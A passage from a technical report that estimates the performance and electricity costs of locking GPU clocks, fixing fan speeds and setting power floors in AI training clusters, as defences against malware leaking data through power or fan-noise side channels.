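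Power and temperature limits can also override a lock. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the H200 held every locked clock up to 1,590 MHz, but not the highest setting of 1,980 MHz. A secure configuration combines a high power cap with a clock low enough that the GPU never reaches the cap. If the site's electricity supply forces a low cap, the clock has to be locked lower still. The lock needs a lower bound as well as an upper one, because an idle GPU otherwise reduces its clock to save power.

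### Why energy use falls and then rises

A lower clock slows training but also saves electricity. The part of a chip's power that comes from its switching circuits, called dynamic power, is

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*,

where *C* is the capacitance of the circuits that switch, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock frequency. A slower chip can work at a lower voltage, and the firmware reduces the two together. If voltage falls in proportion to frequency, dynamic power falls with the cube of frequency, so a 10% lower clock cuts it by 27%.

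The energy used in a step is power multiplied by time. A given calculation takes the same number of clock cycles at any speed, so a lower frequency by itself saves no dynamic energy. The saving comes from the lower voltage that a lower frequency allows, and it stops growing once the chip reaches its minimum voltage. The chip also draws static power whether or not its circuits switch, so a longer step uses more static energy. Energy per step therefore falls at first and then rises as the frequency drops.

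The table gives a simplified example in which *c* is 0.7, static power is 30% of the total at full speed, and voltage falls in proportion to the clock until the clock reaches 80%.

| Clock | Step time | Throughput loss | Power | Energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 108% | 7% | 81% | 87% |
| 80% | 118% | 15% | 66% | 77% |
| 70% | 130% | 23% | 61% | 80% |
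| 60% | 147% | 32% | 57% | 83% |

In *Characterizing Energy and Performance for Distributed Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Strati and Klimovic (2026) trained a small language model on an A100 at clocks from 1,410 down to 240 MHz. As the clock fell, energy per step dropped to a minimum and then rose. For Llama 3, Braga and colleagues found that energy use was lowest at 1,170 MHz, or 83% of the highest setting. Static power can be a large part of the total. When Ma and colleagues cut the H200's clock to a fifth during text generation, its power fell by only about a third.

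For newer hardware, the best public figures come from Ardestani and colleagues at Meta, who used simulations to plan the GB200 cluster described in the previous section. They projected a 5% performance loss at 1,000 watts, which is 16.7% less power than 1,200 watts, and a 12% loss at 900 watts, which is 25% less.

These are projections for a power cap. A lock on the core clock with the same average power could reduce performance more, because it stops the GPU from speeding up during lighter work. At low settings, though, the lock might reduce performance less, because it leaves the memory at full speed, while a low power cap can slow it. On the GB200, memory bandwidth is the same at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, but drops by 15% at 800 watts.

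*Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* adds measurements from a gaming card, the RTX 3080 Ti, running parts of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose one clock setting for the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, and one for the backward pass, where it computes gradients. The next table shows the results on a common scale, the energy the GPUs use for the same amount of work.

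| Study and hardware | Setting | Throughput loss | Energy for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braga and colleagues, A100 | 1,290 MHz | 4.8% | −9% |
| Braga and colleagues, A100 | 1,170 MHz | 15% | −22% |
| *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS*, RTX 3080 Ti | best product of time and energy | 9.3% | −25% |
| Ardestani and colleagues, GB200 (simulated) | 1,000-watt cap | 5% | −12% |
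| Ardestani and colleagues, GB200 (simulated) | 900-watt cap | 12% | −15% |

The energy savings from locking clocks are worth much less than the lost work. Take the hypothetical cluster from the first section, which costs $100 million a year for hardware and building and $10 million for electricity. A lock at 1,290 MHz would cost it $5.2 million a year in lost work. Each job would take 5% longer and use 9% less GPU energy, so the GPUs' annual electricity use would fall by 13%. If the whole electricity bill fell by 13%, the cluster would save $1.3 million, for a net cost of $3.9 million. At 1,170 MHz, where energy use is lowest, the net cost would be $13.4 million. The real savings would be smaller, because network equipment and CPUs would use about as much power as before. An operator who needs a lock should therefore choose the highest clock that all the GPUs can sustain, even though a lower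 one would use less energy.

### Layouts that tolerate a lower clock

The share *c* depends on how the operator divides the model among the GPUs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 350-million-parameter model on two servers, each with four A100s. Layouts that relied mainly on data parallelism slowed down most at lower clocks. Their GPUs were busy nearly all the time, so any loss of speed lengthened the step.

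Some layouts with more pipeline parallelism lost less speed, because idle time in the pipeline absorbed part of the slowdown. Zhang and colleagues therefore lowered the clocks of the stages with the most idle time first, then the clocks of all stages together. An operator could do the same with locks, because GPUs can be locked at different clock frequencies, just as they can be held at different power levels.

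At full speed, the fastest layout plotted was data-parallel and also used the least energy, so the pipeline layouts' tolerance of lower clocks is not a reason to switch to them. They tolerated lower clocks because they were already idle some of the time. The largest models need pipelines anyway, and for them this idle time reduces the performance lost to a clock lock. The tests used eight GPUs and a very small model, so they are a limited guide to the size of that reduction.

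### The energy savings a constant clock rules out

A constant clock also prevents the operator from saving energy by matching the clock to the work. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* estimates the possible savings. Using one clock setting per pass could cut energy use by only about 2% without slowing the work. The saving rose to 14.6%, with a slowdown of 0.6%, when the researchers chose the best clocks for each of 46 kernels.

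The gain comes from differences between kernels. Many matrix multiplications need the full core clock but can run with slower memory. Other kernels mostly wait for data. One of these, which applies a simple function to each number, used a third less energy at a core clock of 630 MHz than at up to 2,100 MHz, and took almost exactly the same time.

The full saving is a sum of results from kernels measured separately. Operators can't achieve it yet, because a GPU often takes longer to change its clock than a kernel takes to run. The same method saved 9.6% on a second card, an A4000.

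Braga and colleagues' system works on current hardware because it changes the clock only between longer phases of a step. When a GPU would otherwise wait for slow data or a slow neighbour, the system lowers the GPU's clock so that it finishes just in time. Across twelve models on one server, this improved energy efficiency by an average of 17% and lengthened training by 4%.

An operator who locks the clocks for security cannot use either method, since both vary the clock speed with the workload. Clusters that run on the firmware's default clocks don't have these savings today, so they would not lose them by locking the clocks. The missed savings would matter more if such methods became standard, because the operator would then pay more for electricity than competitors. In the hypothetical cluster, a 15% saving would be worth $1.5 million a year.

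### Can equal clocks pay for themselves?

Locking the clocks might recover some of the lost performance by making the GPUs equally fast, so that they spend less time waiting for each other. The analysis by Kurzynski and colleagues supports this, as do the 3 to 7% gains that *PACER* reports from limiting clocks. Direct tests of locked clocks have been less encouraging.

Sinha and colleagues ran an early test of pinning (locking) GPU clocks in 2022. Most of the clusters they studied did not let them change the clocks, so they used a small one with 12 V100s. Running times varied by about as much with pinned clocks as without, which disagreed with earlier research, possibly because heavy matrix multiplication pushes a V100 to its 300-watt limit. A GPU at its power limit lowers its clock even if it is pinned.

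Another of their results suggests equal clocks don't guarantee equal speed. They trained an image-recognition model on single GPUs in the Texas cluster. This used less power, so all the GPUs ran at the full 1,530 MHz, but their speeds differed by 14%. Clock differences didn't explain the variation in this more varied work, although they did for matrix multiplication.

In the newest test, *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) timed about 300,000 data exchanges during the fine-tuning of four language models, on servers with four to eight A100, H100 or H200 GPUs. GPUs with identical work arrived at the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In an eight-GPU server, waiting took up nearly 40% of the time for exchanges within layers. They traced 78% of the waiting to differences in how long matrix multiplications took, and suspected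 that the firmware's constant clock changes were a cause. Pinning the clocks reduced the waiting but did not end it, and slowed training by up to 14%.

A rough calculation shows that a small cut in clock speed can cancel the gain. Suppose exchanges take 12% of a step and 40% of that is waiting, so waiting makes up about 5% of the step. With *c* at 0.7, a lock that removed all the waiting could lower the clock by about 6% before the job became slower than it was without the lock. Since a lock removes only part of the waiting, the real limit is lower.

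The slowdown from locking clocks also depends on whether the same GPU is always the slowest. If it is, the others already wait for it, so locking them all at its clock barely slows the job and saves power. Kurzynski and colleagues found this in one of their two servers, where a single GPU was behind the others nearly all the time. In their other server, one GPU was usually the slowest, but several took turns. Devraj and colleagues found that the slowest GPU changed from one exchange to the next. When the slowest GPU changes, each GPU is slow only some of the time, and a lock set to the lowest clock any of them falls to is lower than the clocks the job usually waits for.

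A cluster with a few permanently slow GPUs is therefore the most likely place for a lock to make up for the slowdown it causes. But the operator of such a cluster could gain more speed by replacing those GPUs or improving their cooling. A cautious estimate should assume that reduced waiting offsets only a small part of the slowdown from the lock.

### Sites that run out of power

A lower clock can raise the total output of a site if electricity limits how many GPUs it can run. Meta planned its GB200 cluster this way. If *p* is the power limit of each GPU, *f*(*p*) its performance and *g*(*p*) the power that the whole site needs per GPU, a site with a supply of *P* can run *P*/*g*(*p*) GPUs. Its total throughput is

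*T*(*p*) = *P* × *f*(*p*)/*g*(*p*).

The best power limit is the one that gives the most performance per watt of site power. Meta projects that a site running its GPUs at 1,000 watts would deliver 9% more performance than one with fewer GPUs at 1,200 watts. At 900 watts, the gain shrinks to 6%. Since each GPU is 5% slower at 1,000 watts, the 9% gain implies about 15% more GPUs. The increase is 15% rather than 20% because each GPU also needs network equipment and a share of other hardware.

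Meta chose a limit of 960 watts per GPU, or 80% of the rated power. Its plans had room for 86,000 GPUs at this setting, compared with 74,000 at 1,200 watts. With 16% more GPUs, each about 4% slower, total throughput would rise by about 11%. Meta installed about 83,000, partly because its network switches had limited ports. After measurements showed some unused power, Meta raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by 2 to 3%.

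In *Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput*, Ding, Antepara and colleagues make a similar case for scientific computing. Each node of Perlmutter, a supercomputer in California, needs up to 2,340 watts: 400 for each of its four A100s and 740 for its other parts. Halving the GPU limit would cut this to 1,540 watts, making room for 52% more nodes. They estimate that a future system with suitable caps could reach up to 1.8 times the throughput on the same power budget. Many scientific programs run GPUs well below their power limit, so a cap slows them little, but large training jobs would gain much less from one.

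All of these gains require the operator to buy more GPUs and have room for them. In Meta's plan, 16% more GPUs bring 11% more throughput, so each unit of work needs slightly more hardware. That is worthwhile for a company that can't get more electricity. But if the operator locks the clocks of an existing cluster and leaves the freed power unused, the cluster does less work and the operator gains only a lower electricity bill.

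Locking clock frequencies adds less of a slowdown at a site that already caps GPU power to fit more GPUs. The baseline there is the clock frequency that the slowest GPUs reach under the existing cap, not their frequency at full power. At Meta, the cap already causes part of the slowdown that a lock would cause on an uncapped cluster.

### What random clocks would cost

An operator could vary the clock at random instead of fixing it, much as the *Maya* defence varies power. The cost depends heavily on whether the GPUs change frequency together.

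Suppose each GPU independently picks a clock between 90% and 100% of its maximum, with every value equally likely, and keeps it for at least one full step. The average clock is 95%, but the job waits for the slowest GPU. Among *N* GPUs, the lowest clock is on average

90% + 10%/(*N* + 1).

This is 91.1% for eight GPUs and 90.01% for 1,000, so a large job runs almost as slowly as if every GPU were locked at 90%. Its steps take 7.8% longer when *c* is 0.7.

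Changing the clock many times within a step would only partly help, because GPUs that split the work of each layer also wait for each other many times per step. In a group of eight, the slowest clock at any moment would still average 91.1%, and the step would take about 6.8% longer.

If all the GPUs follow one shared random sequence, none waits for another with a lower clock. The average of *f*₀/*f* over the range is then 1.054, and the step takes 3.8% longer, which is about the same as with a constant clock at 95% and roughly half the slowdown without a shared sequence.

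The GPUs would still not change clock speed at exactly the same moment. Braga and colleagues found that reaching a new clock speed took an average of 8.4 milliseconds on an A100, 32 on the newer GH200 and 121 on a V100, though some changes took seconds. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) reports that even four A100s in the same server took different amounts of time to make the same change. After each change, the faster GPUs would briefly wait for the others. This would hardly matter if the clock changed once a minute, but could waste a good deal of time if it changed several times a second.

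A random clock is also slower than a constant one at the top of the same range. If every GPU can sustain 100%, the operator could lock them all there, which would avoid the 3.8% slowdown and leave no signal in the clock. An operator might still accept the slowdown because changes in the clock also change the power draw, which makes a message sent through power harder to read. Using the same random sequence on every machine hides the message less well, because an eavesdropper can measure the sequence's effect on one machine and subtract it from another's signal.

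## What fixed fan speeds cost

A locked clock stays constant only while the chip is cool enough to sustain it, so an operator who also fixes the fan speed has to set it high. Fans that run faster than necessary waste electricity. In an air-cooled server with eight GPUs, the waste can reach about a kilowatt. In newer racks, where liquid carries away most of the heat, the fans draw too little power for the waste to matter much.

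### How fan speed follows load

The BMC's control loop measures how far a temperature is above its target, the error *e*, and calculates the fans' drive setting *u* from the error's present size, its accumulated past and its rate of change:

*u* = *K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × ∫*e* d*t* + *K*₃ × d*e*/d*t*.

The constants *K* determine how strongly the fans respond to each. Abera and Chen (2026) point out in *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* that this method reacts to errors only after they occur, so it can be slow.

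Malware can speed up the fans without sending the BMC a command. It runs heavy calculations that warm the chips, and the BMC raises the fan speed in response. To prevent this, the operator has to make the fan speed independent of the server's temperature, because blocking manual commands to the BMC isn't enough.

Fan speed should change little during a long training job anyway, because the pauses in each step usually last seconds or less, too short for a heavy heat sink to cool much. Locking the fans at exactly the speed the job needs would therefore cost almost nothing. The cost comes from having to set them faster than that to allow for hotter air, heavier work and broken fans.

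### Choosing a speed for the worst case

In Abera and Chen's model of a server, the air warms on its way through by

Δ*T* = *P*/(*ρ* × *c* × *Q*)

once temperatures have settled, where *P* is the heat the server gives off, *ρ* the density of air, *c* its heat capacity and *Q* the airflow. If the incoming air gets 10°C warmer and the airflow stays the same, the outgoing air and the chips also get about 10°C warmer.

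NVIDIA rates its DGX H100, an air-cooled server with eight GPUs, for incoming air of 5 to 30°C. The server gives off up to 11.3 kilowatts of heat, and its fans move 31 cubic metres of air a minute at 80% of full drive. By the formula, the air warms by about 18°C, so air that enters at 30°C leaves at 48°C. Air that enters at 20°C could warm by 28°C and still leave at 48°C, so the server would need only 64% of the airflow. Fans at a fixed speed have to supply the full airflow all year.

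The air entering a server can also be warmer than the room's thermostat setting. *ETCInfer* (2026), a paper on cooling AI data centres, compares two layouts at the same setting and reports higher intake temperatures in the one that let more hot exhaust air mix back in. The fixed fan speed has to suit the hottest intake in the hall.

The heaviest load depends on the training software. Go and colleagues found that larger microbatches raised peak power and temperature, even when they did not speed up training. Overlapping communication with computation also raised peak temperature. A fan speed that suits one job may therefore be too low for the next, so an operator has to test each new configuration or set the fan speed with a safety margin.

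### The fan laws

For a given fan and air path, airflow rises in proportion to speed, and the pressure the fan produces rises with the square of speed. The power needed to move air is pressure multiplied by airflow, so it rises with the cube of speed. If the fans draw *P*₀ at speed *s*₀, their power at speed *s* is

*P* = *P*₀ × (*s*/*s*₀)³.

Fans that draw 300 watts at 60% speed therefore draw 300 × (100/60)³, or about 1,390 watts, at full speed. They would move 67% more air, but the extra 1,090 watts would add about 14% to the draw of an 8-kilowatt server. In the DGX example, maintaining the airflow needed for 30°C air when the air is at 20°C takes nearly four times the necessary fan power.

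Real servers follow the cube law only roughly. The percentage an operator sets is usually the strength of the drive signal, which need not be proportional to fan speed, and the fans' electronics use some power at any speed. Some servers may also switch fans on and off. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a bank of single-speed fans draws power in steps as more fans switch on. Running half the fans at full speed takes half the full power, whereas running them all at half speed would take an eighth under the cube law.

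Rohr, Neškovic and Lindenstruth (2018), in *The L-CSC cluster*, measured how fan speed affected server power in a German GPU cluster from 2014. They took out the GPUs, so that changes in chip temperature could not affect the result, and found that power rose more steeply above 40% fan speed. With the GPUs back in and under heavy load, 40% was also the most efficient speed, because slower fans left the chips hotter and hotter chips draw more power. The best speed for a modern server will be different, but an operator can measure its fan curve with the same test.

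### Fan power in real servers

*Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026) reports that fans took 6% of the power of servers with eight A40 or A100 GPUs under mixed workloads. Fans take a larger share in thin servers, because small fans have to spin fast to move enough air. The hardware review site ServeTheHome put their share at 12 to 20% of peak power in a single-GH200 Supermicro server less than five centimetres high.

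*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared an air-cooled server with a liquid-cooled one, each with eight H100s. While fine-tuning five language models, the air-cooled server drew 1.1 to 1.2 kilowatts more. The GPUs accounted for about 150 to 170 watts of the difference. The remaining 0.9 to 1.1 kilowatts, or 14 to 17% of the server's power, is a rough estimate of what the fans drew.

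The comparison is imperfect because the fans had no separate meter and the servers had different CPUs. When Latif and colleagues trained a video model called X-CLIP, the air-cooled server drew only 85 watts more than the liquid-cooled one, although its GPUs gave off nearly as much heat as with the language models. Fans alone can't explain why the gap differed so much between models. The liquid-cooled server also had four fans, compared with eight in the air-cooled one, so the comparison leaves out some fan power.

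| Source | Hardware | Fans' share of power |
|---|---|---|
| Afzal and colleagues | eight A40s or A100s, air-cooled | 6% |
| ServeTheHome | one GH200, thin air-cooled server | 12–20% of peak |
| Latif and colleagues | eight H100s, air-cooled | perhaps 14–17%, from comparison with liquid cooling |
| Ardestani and colleagues | rack of 36 GB200s, mostly liquid-cooled | 0.5%, plus 3% for separate cooling racks |

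If the fans in the air-cooled H100 server drew 1 kilowatt at 80% speed, they would draw about 1.95 kilowatts at full speed. Locking them at full speed would add 12% to the 8.2 kilowatts the server drew in a full-load stress test. This is close to the 14% in the earlier example, even though the fans start from a very different speed and power. The increase would be smaller if the fans already ran near full speed.

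Faster fans recover a little of this by cooling the chips. The GPUs in the liquid-cooled server did the same work on 4 to 5% less power, but they were much cooler than faster fans could make them. Faster fans would therefore save at most about 170 watts in a server like this one.

For the hypothetical cluster with a $10 million electricity bill, a 12% increase adds $1.2 million a year. The percentage increase is larger for idle servers. ServeTheHome's *Supermicro SYS-821GE-TNHR 8x NVIDIA H200 GPU Air Cooled AI Server* reports a draw of just over 2 kilowatts at idle and around 10 at peak, so an extra kilowatt would raise the idle draw by almost half.

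Running fans at full speed is also very loud. NVIDIA's *Sound Mitigation* rates the DGX H100 at 98.7 decibels with the fans at 80% in 30°C air, and warns that one server can reach 106 decibels, which is more than five times the sound power. A hall with many servers would be louder still.

Liquid cooling avoids most of the extra power that fixed fan speeds would use. In Meta's power budget for a GB200 rack, Ardestani and colleagues list 289 watts for fans out of 52,820 watts. But Meta's building doesn't supply chilled water to the racks, so Meta placed two extra racks beside each GPU rack to cool the liquid with air. These extra racks use another 1,585 watts, and the paper doesn't give the fans' share. The fans in these racks also respond to heat, so their speeds must be fixed too.

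The cooling equipment in this budget adds up to 1,874 watts, or 3.5% of the rack's power. If the budget covers the worst case, fixing every fan at its worst-case speed can add at most 3.5%, even compared with having the fans switched off. The real increase would be smaller, because the fans have to run during training anyway.

In the newest hardware, servers on NVIDIA's Rubin platform, liquid does all the cooling, according to the company's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Pumps, and any fans that cool the liquid outside the server, may still change speed with the load. An operator would have to fix those speeds too, or keep listeners away from the equipment.

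### When the fans are too slow

Running fans too slowly can cost far more than running them too fast, because it causes thermal throttling. In the hypothetical cluster, a 1.1% loss of throughput costs as much as the 12% rise in electricity use.

Go and colleagues tested 32 H200s in four servers. The rear GPUs ran up to 27% hotter than the front ones during training and were hotter even at idle. The team also tested a similar-sized cluster of AMD MI250s, each of which contains two chips that work as separate GPUs. The temperatures of the paired chips differed by 5 to 10°C.

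Go and colleagues scale the clock loss from this heat separately for each training configuration, from 0 for the least throttled GPU to 1 for the most throttled. Their results show which GPU positions slow down most, but not by how many megahertz. A fixed fan speed has to be high enough to keep the rear GPUs from throttling below the locked clock, which gives the front GPUs more air than they need.

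Latif and colleagues measured how much faster GPUs run with better cooling. In a two-hour stress test, the air-cooled GPUs ran at 54 to 72°C and the liquid-cooled ones at 41 to 50°C. The air-cooled GPUs averaged 46 trillion calculations a second each and the liquid-cooled ones 54 trillion, so the air-cooled GPUs were about 15% slower. Latif and colleagues attribute this mainly to lower clocks. When they fine-tuned language models, the difference in speed was 1% or less, but the GPUs then averaged under 500 watts each, well below their 700-watt rating. Training a large model from scratch usually draws more power than that, so the slowdown would probably fall between these two results.

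The loss grows quickly near the temperature limit. In the Amazon measurements described earlier, a GPU at 69°C ran its clock 8% slower than the cooler GPUs, and one at 77°C ran 28% slower. If the first GPU sits in 25°C air, it is 44°C hotter than its surroundings. If that difference is inversely proportional to airflow, 15% less air would raise the difference to 52°C and the GPU's temperature to 77°C.

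Slowing the fans by 15% would save 39% of their power, or about 280 watts if they drew 711 watts before. But if one GPU's clock fell from 1.78 to 1.38 GHz and every other GPU had to wait for it, each step would take 20% longer, assuming the core clock limits 70% of the step. This slowdown estimate is pessimistic because a throttled chip gives off less heat and so warms up less. Even a tenth of that slowdown would cost much more than the slower fans save.

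Operators of clusters that answer users' requests can send work away from hot GPUs, and *TAPAS* (2025) describes a scheduler that reduces throttling this way. Synchronous training offers less freedom, because every GPU has to take part in each step. Go and colleagues gave the heavier pipeline stages to the cooler GPUs, which improved efficiency by up to 2%. Also moving some layers from the hot GPUs to the cool ones raised the gain to 4% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. For the larger GPT-3, it reduced efficiency by 7%, because the layers did not divide as evenly. Rearranging the work therefore does not reliably make up for insufficient airflow.

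### Failed fans and wear

When a fan fails in a server with normal controls, the BMC speeds up the others. With locked fan speeds, the airflow drops and the chips get hotter. If one of eight equal fans stops, the others have to turn about 14% faster to move the same air. They may have to turn faster still if hot air flows back through the dead fan.

An operator can build in this margin by running all eight fans 14% faster from the start, which takes 49% more fan power. In the DGX example, the setting would rise from 80% to about 91%. If the server already needs its fans at full speed, a failed fan will probably cause throttling.

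The operator could instead let the BMC override the fixed fan speed when a fan fails or a chip overheats. Malware could then overheat a chip on purpose to change the fan speed. To limit this, the BMC could run the fans at full speed until a technician resets them. Each server could then send only one signal before each reset, and every signal would raise an alarm.

Fixed high speeds also wear out the fans sooner. If a bearing lasts for a fixed number of revolutions, a fan at full speed lasts 60% as long as one at 60% speed. But the extra airflow may help the GPUs last longer, since Go and colleagues note that sustained heat accelerates GPU ageing. A fan costs far less than a GPU, so the main expense of replacing a fan is probably the interruption to training.

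### Changing the speed with the season

A fan speed chosen for the hottest day wastes the most power in winter, at least where outdoor temperatures affect the air in the hall. If the incoming air is at 30°C for three months of the year and 20°C for the other nine, the fans need only 27% as much power in the cooler months, by the earlier calculation. Using one speed for summer and another for the rest of the year would then cut yearly fan energy by 55%.

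Changing the fan speed on dates fixed in advance gives up almost no security, because malware can't influence the calendar. The operator could also set the speed by an outdoor thermometer, as long as the servers' exhaust doesn't warm it. A sensor at the server's intake is less safe in a hall where hot air recirculates, since malware could warm it by increasing the load.

Sites that cool their indoor air to a constant temperature gain little from seasonal speeds, because the building's cooling equipment, rather than the fans, works harder in hot weather. Ardestani and colleagues recorded the daily peak power of such equipment at Meta for ten months. It rose in summer and at times exceeded what Meta had planned for. An operator who wants to keep the whole site's power constant would have to deal with this equipment separately.

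### A few speeds instead of one

The operator could also let the fans follow the load, but only in coarse steps or at long intervals. This recovers some of the wasted power but lets some information out. If malware can choose among *k* speeds once every interval *t*, it can send at most log₂(*k*)/*t* bits per unit of time. The table shows how long one server would take to send a 256-bit encryption key this way, assuming the malware controls the choice perfectly and the listener never misreads a speed.

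| Rule for the fan speed | Highest rate | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Four speeds, one choice an hour | 2 bits an hour | 5.3 days |
| Two speeds, one choice an hour | 1 bit an hour | 10.7 days |
| Four speeds, one choice a day | 2 bits a day | 128 days |
| Dates fixed in advance | none | never |

The fan attack in *Fansmitter* needed only about 17 minutes to send the key at its faster rate, so even hourly speed changes are a large improvement. But these rates are for one server. If a listener could tell 128 servers apart, malware could spread the key across them and send it in a single interval. Running all the fans in the hall at one common speed would prevent this, but if that speed follows the hottest server, malware on one server can still raise it for all of them.

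Coarse steps also save less power than continuous control. With steps at 40, 60, 80 and 100%, a server that needs 65% has to run its fans at 80%, which takes 1.9 times as much fan power as running them at 65%.

Slow, continuous changes are harder to make safe. A fan that may change by one percentage point a minute can still settle at many different speeds, and a sensitive microphone may pick up the differences. The fan would also take 40 minutes to go from 60% to full speed, long after a new job had heated the chips. The operator would have to speed up the fans before the job began, so a listener would know when training was about to start.

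## What power floors cost during training and when idle

Even with its clocks locked and fans fixed, a GPU draws less power whenever it waits for other GPUs. A power floor fills these dips by burning extra power. A floor near the hardware's maximum probably adds 10 to 17% to the electricity the GPUs use in training. It adds more if the operator also keeps it on while the cluster is idle. Grid operators don't ask for this, but a defence against leaks requires it.

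### How the GB200's floor works

The operator programs each GPU with a profile, a stored group of settings. NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, a page in the manual for its GPU management library, describes how software selects and edits these profiles. Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA explain the main settings, which take effect at different stages of a job:

1. When the job starts, the ramp-up rate limits how fast the GPU's power may rise. At 100 watts a second, a GPU that idles at 200 watts would take about nine seconds to reach 1,080 watts, or 90% of a 1,200-watt rating.
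2. While the job runs, the floor sets the least power the GPU may draw. Above the floor, power can vary freely.
3. When the work stops, the stop delay sets how long the GPU stays at the floor in case the work resumes.
4. If the work does not resume in time, the ramp-down rate limits how fast the power falls to its idle level.

In a demonstration on a GB200 with an artificial load and a floor of 65% of thermal design power (TDP), the recorded power went through all four stages.

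The ramps exist because power stations can't change their output instantly. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper on smoothing the power draw of training racks, puts the limit for fast gas turbines at 10 to 20 megawatts a minute.

Ramps can also slow training. If a pause lasts longer than the stop delay, the GPU ramps down and then must ramp up gradually before it can work at full speed. A short delay saves electricity but risks losing training time. In the hypothetical cluster from the first section, which costs $100 million a year for hardware and building and $10 million for electricity, a second of lost training costs about as much as holding a 90% floor for 20 seconds of idling. The operator should therefore choose a delay longer than any ordinary pause, even without a security reason.

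Some newer settings reduce the extra power used by the floor but make it less secure. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi describes a secondary floor that applies while the GPU is busy. The main floor takes over only when average power over a recent period drops below a threshold. If the secondary floor is lower than the main one, short dips go deeper and the GPU uses less power. Another setting bases the main floor on the GPU's recent average power instead of a fixed percentage, so malware could move the floor by changing the load. Setting their time windows to zero disables both options.

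A developer can program the profile through the server's operating system. NVIDIA's library requires root or administrator rights to choose a profile, edit it or switch the feature off. An administrator can also override the profile. Since malware may gain those rights, the operator has to make sure that only the cloud provider's out-of-band channel can lower the floor or turn it off.

### How much energy a floor adds

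If *P*(*t*) is the power a GPU would draw at time *t* without a floor, and *F* is the floor, the GPU has to burn *F* − *P*(*t*) whenever its draw would be below *F*, and nothing otherwise. The extra energy, as a share of what the GPU would have used anyway, is

*e* = average of max(0, *F* − *P*(*t*)) / average of *P*(*t*).

For example, a GPU that runs at its full TDP 80% of the time and at 20% of TDP the rest of the time draws an average of 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 20% = 84% of TDP. A 90% floor adds 70% of TDP for a fifth of the time, or 14% of TDP on average, so *e* is 14/84 = 16.7%. A 65% floor adds 45% of TDP for a fifth of the time, or 9% on average, so *e* is 9/84 = 10.7%.

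The result depends heavily on how long and how deep the dips in power are. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the high-power phase took up 55 to 80% of each step, and power fell about 30% from its peak in training and 80% in fine-tuning. The table applies the formula to these extremes, with peak power set to the GPU's TDP.

| Time at full TDP | Draw during the rest | Extra energy, 90% floor | Extra energy, 65% floor |
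|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% of TDP | 4.3% | 0% |
| 55% | 70% of TDP | 10.4% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% of TDP | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| 55% | 20% of TDP | 49% | 32% |

Jensen and colleagues report that an H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds when the GPU switches from computing to communicating. They estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs could draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating.

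Choukse and colleagues provide the best estimate for a real job. They recorded the power of a large training job on H100 servers and used Microsoft's power simulator to calculate that a floor of 90% would have raised its total energy use by 10.5%. A GPU that alternated between full TDP and 20% of TDP would have the same increase if it spent about 13% of its time at the lower level. The H100 has no power floor feature, so the estimate applies a feature of newer hardware to a workload recorded on an older GPU. It also covers only one job, and judging by the table, jobs with longer pauses could need several times as much extra energy.

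Jensen and colleagues calculate that wasting 5% of the electricity of a 30-megawatt cluster costs more than $1.3 million a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. At the same price, wasting 10.5% would cost about $2.8 million.

The formula gives the percentage increase in the GPUs' energy, so the percentage increase in the whole bill is smaller. In Ardestani and colleagues' published rack budget for Meta's GB200 cluster, GPUs and their memory take 34,560 of 52,820 watts, or 65%. If they account for the same share of the hypothetical cluster's $10 million bill, the 90% floor in the worked example costs $1.1 million a year and the 65% floor costs $0.7 million.

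### Matching the floor to a locked clock

The cheaper floor, 65% of TDP, leaves much more room for a signal. Brief peaks can reach at least 110% of TDP, so power can still vary by 45% of TDP above that floor, compared with 20% above the GB200's highest setting of 90%. Even some utilities would find the variation above the 90% floor too large, such as the one in an example by Choukse and colleagues that lets a job's power vary by only 10%.

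A clock lock can narrow the gap between the GPU's high and low power draw by reducing the draw during computation. Suppose the lock reduces that draw to 75% of TDP, and it still falls to 20% for a fifth of the time. The average draw is then 64% of TDP. A 75% floor adds 17% to the energy the locked GPU would otherwise use, and leaves almost no variation in the job's power apart from brief peaks. A 90% floor would waste more energy, adding 41%, because the GPU would have to burn extra power even while computing.

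The floor has to match the most power that malware could draw, which may be more than training draws at the same clock. If a program designed to draw as much power as possible could reach 85% of TDP, the operator would need an 85% floor, and the extra energy would rise to 33%. An operator who runs the clocks slower for security should therefore measure the GPU's highest draw at the chosen clock and set the floor there. GPUs of the same model differ in power at the same clock, so each needs its own measurement.

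This approach may also suit a site that already limits its GPUs' power. Meta caps its GB200s at 1,020 watts, which is 85% of their 1,200-watt rating. A 90% floor would be above the cap, and an 85% floor would equal it. But a cap lets the clock vary with the work, so the site would still need a clock lock.

### Dummy calculations as an alternative

Software can raise a GPU's power by running unneeded calculations, even on older GPUs that lack the hardware feature. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that shares the GPU with the training job. When the GPU's activity drops, Firefly multiplies matrices to keep power at up to 100% of TDP, so it could add to the hardware floor where 90% is too low.

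Firefly should stop when training resumes, but the GPU's activity counters don't show which program is causing the activity, so Firefly has to pause regularly to check. Its calculations also compete with training for the chip, though the team reduced the slowdown to less than 5%. Firefly also needed a considerable number of CPU cores to process power readings every millisecond. Because the two programs share one GPU context, a fault in Firefly can also crash the training job.

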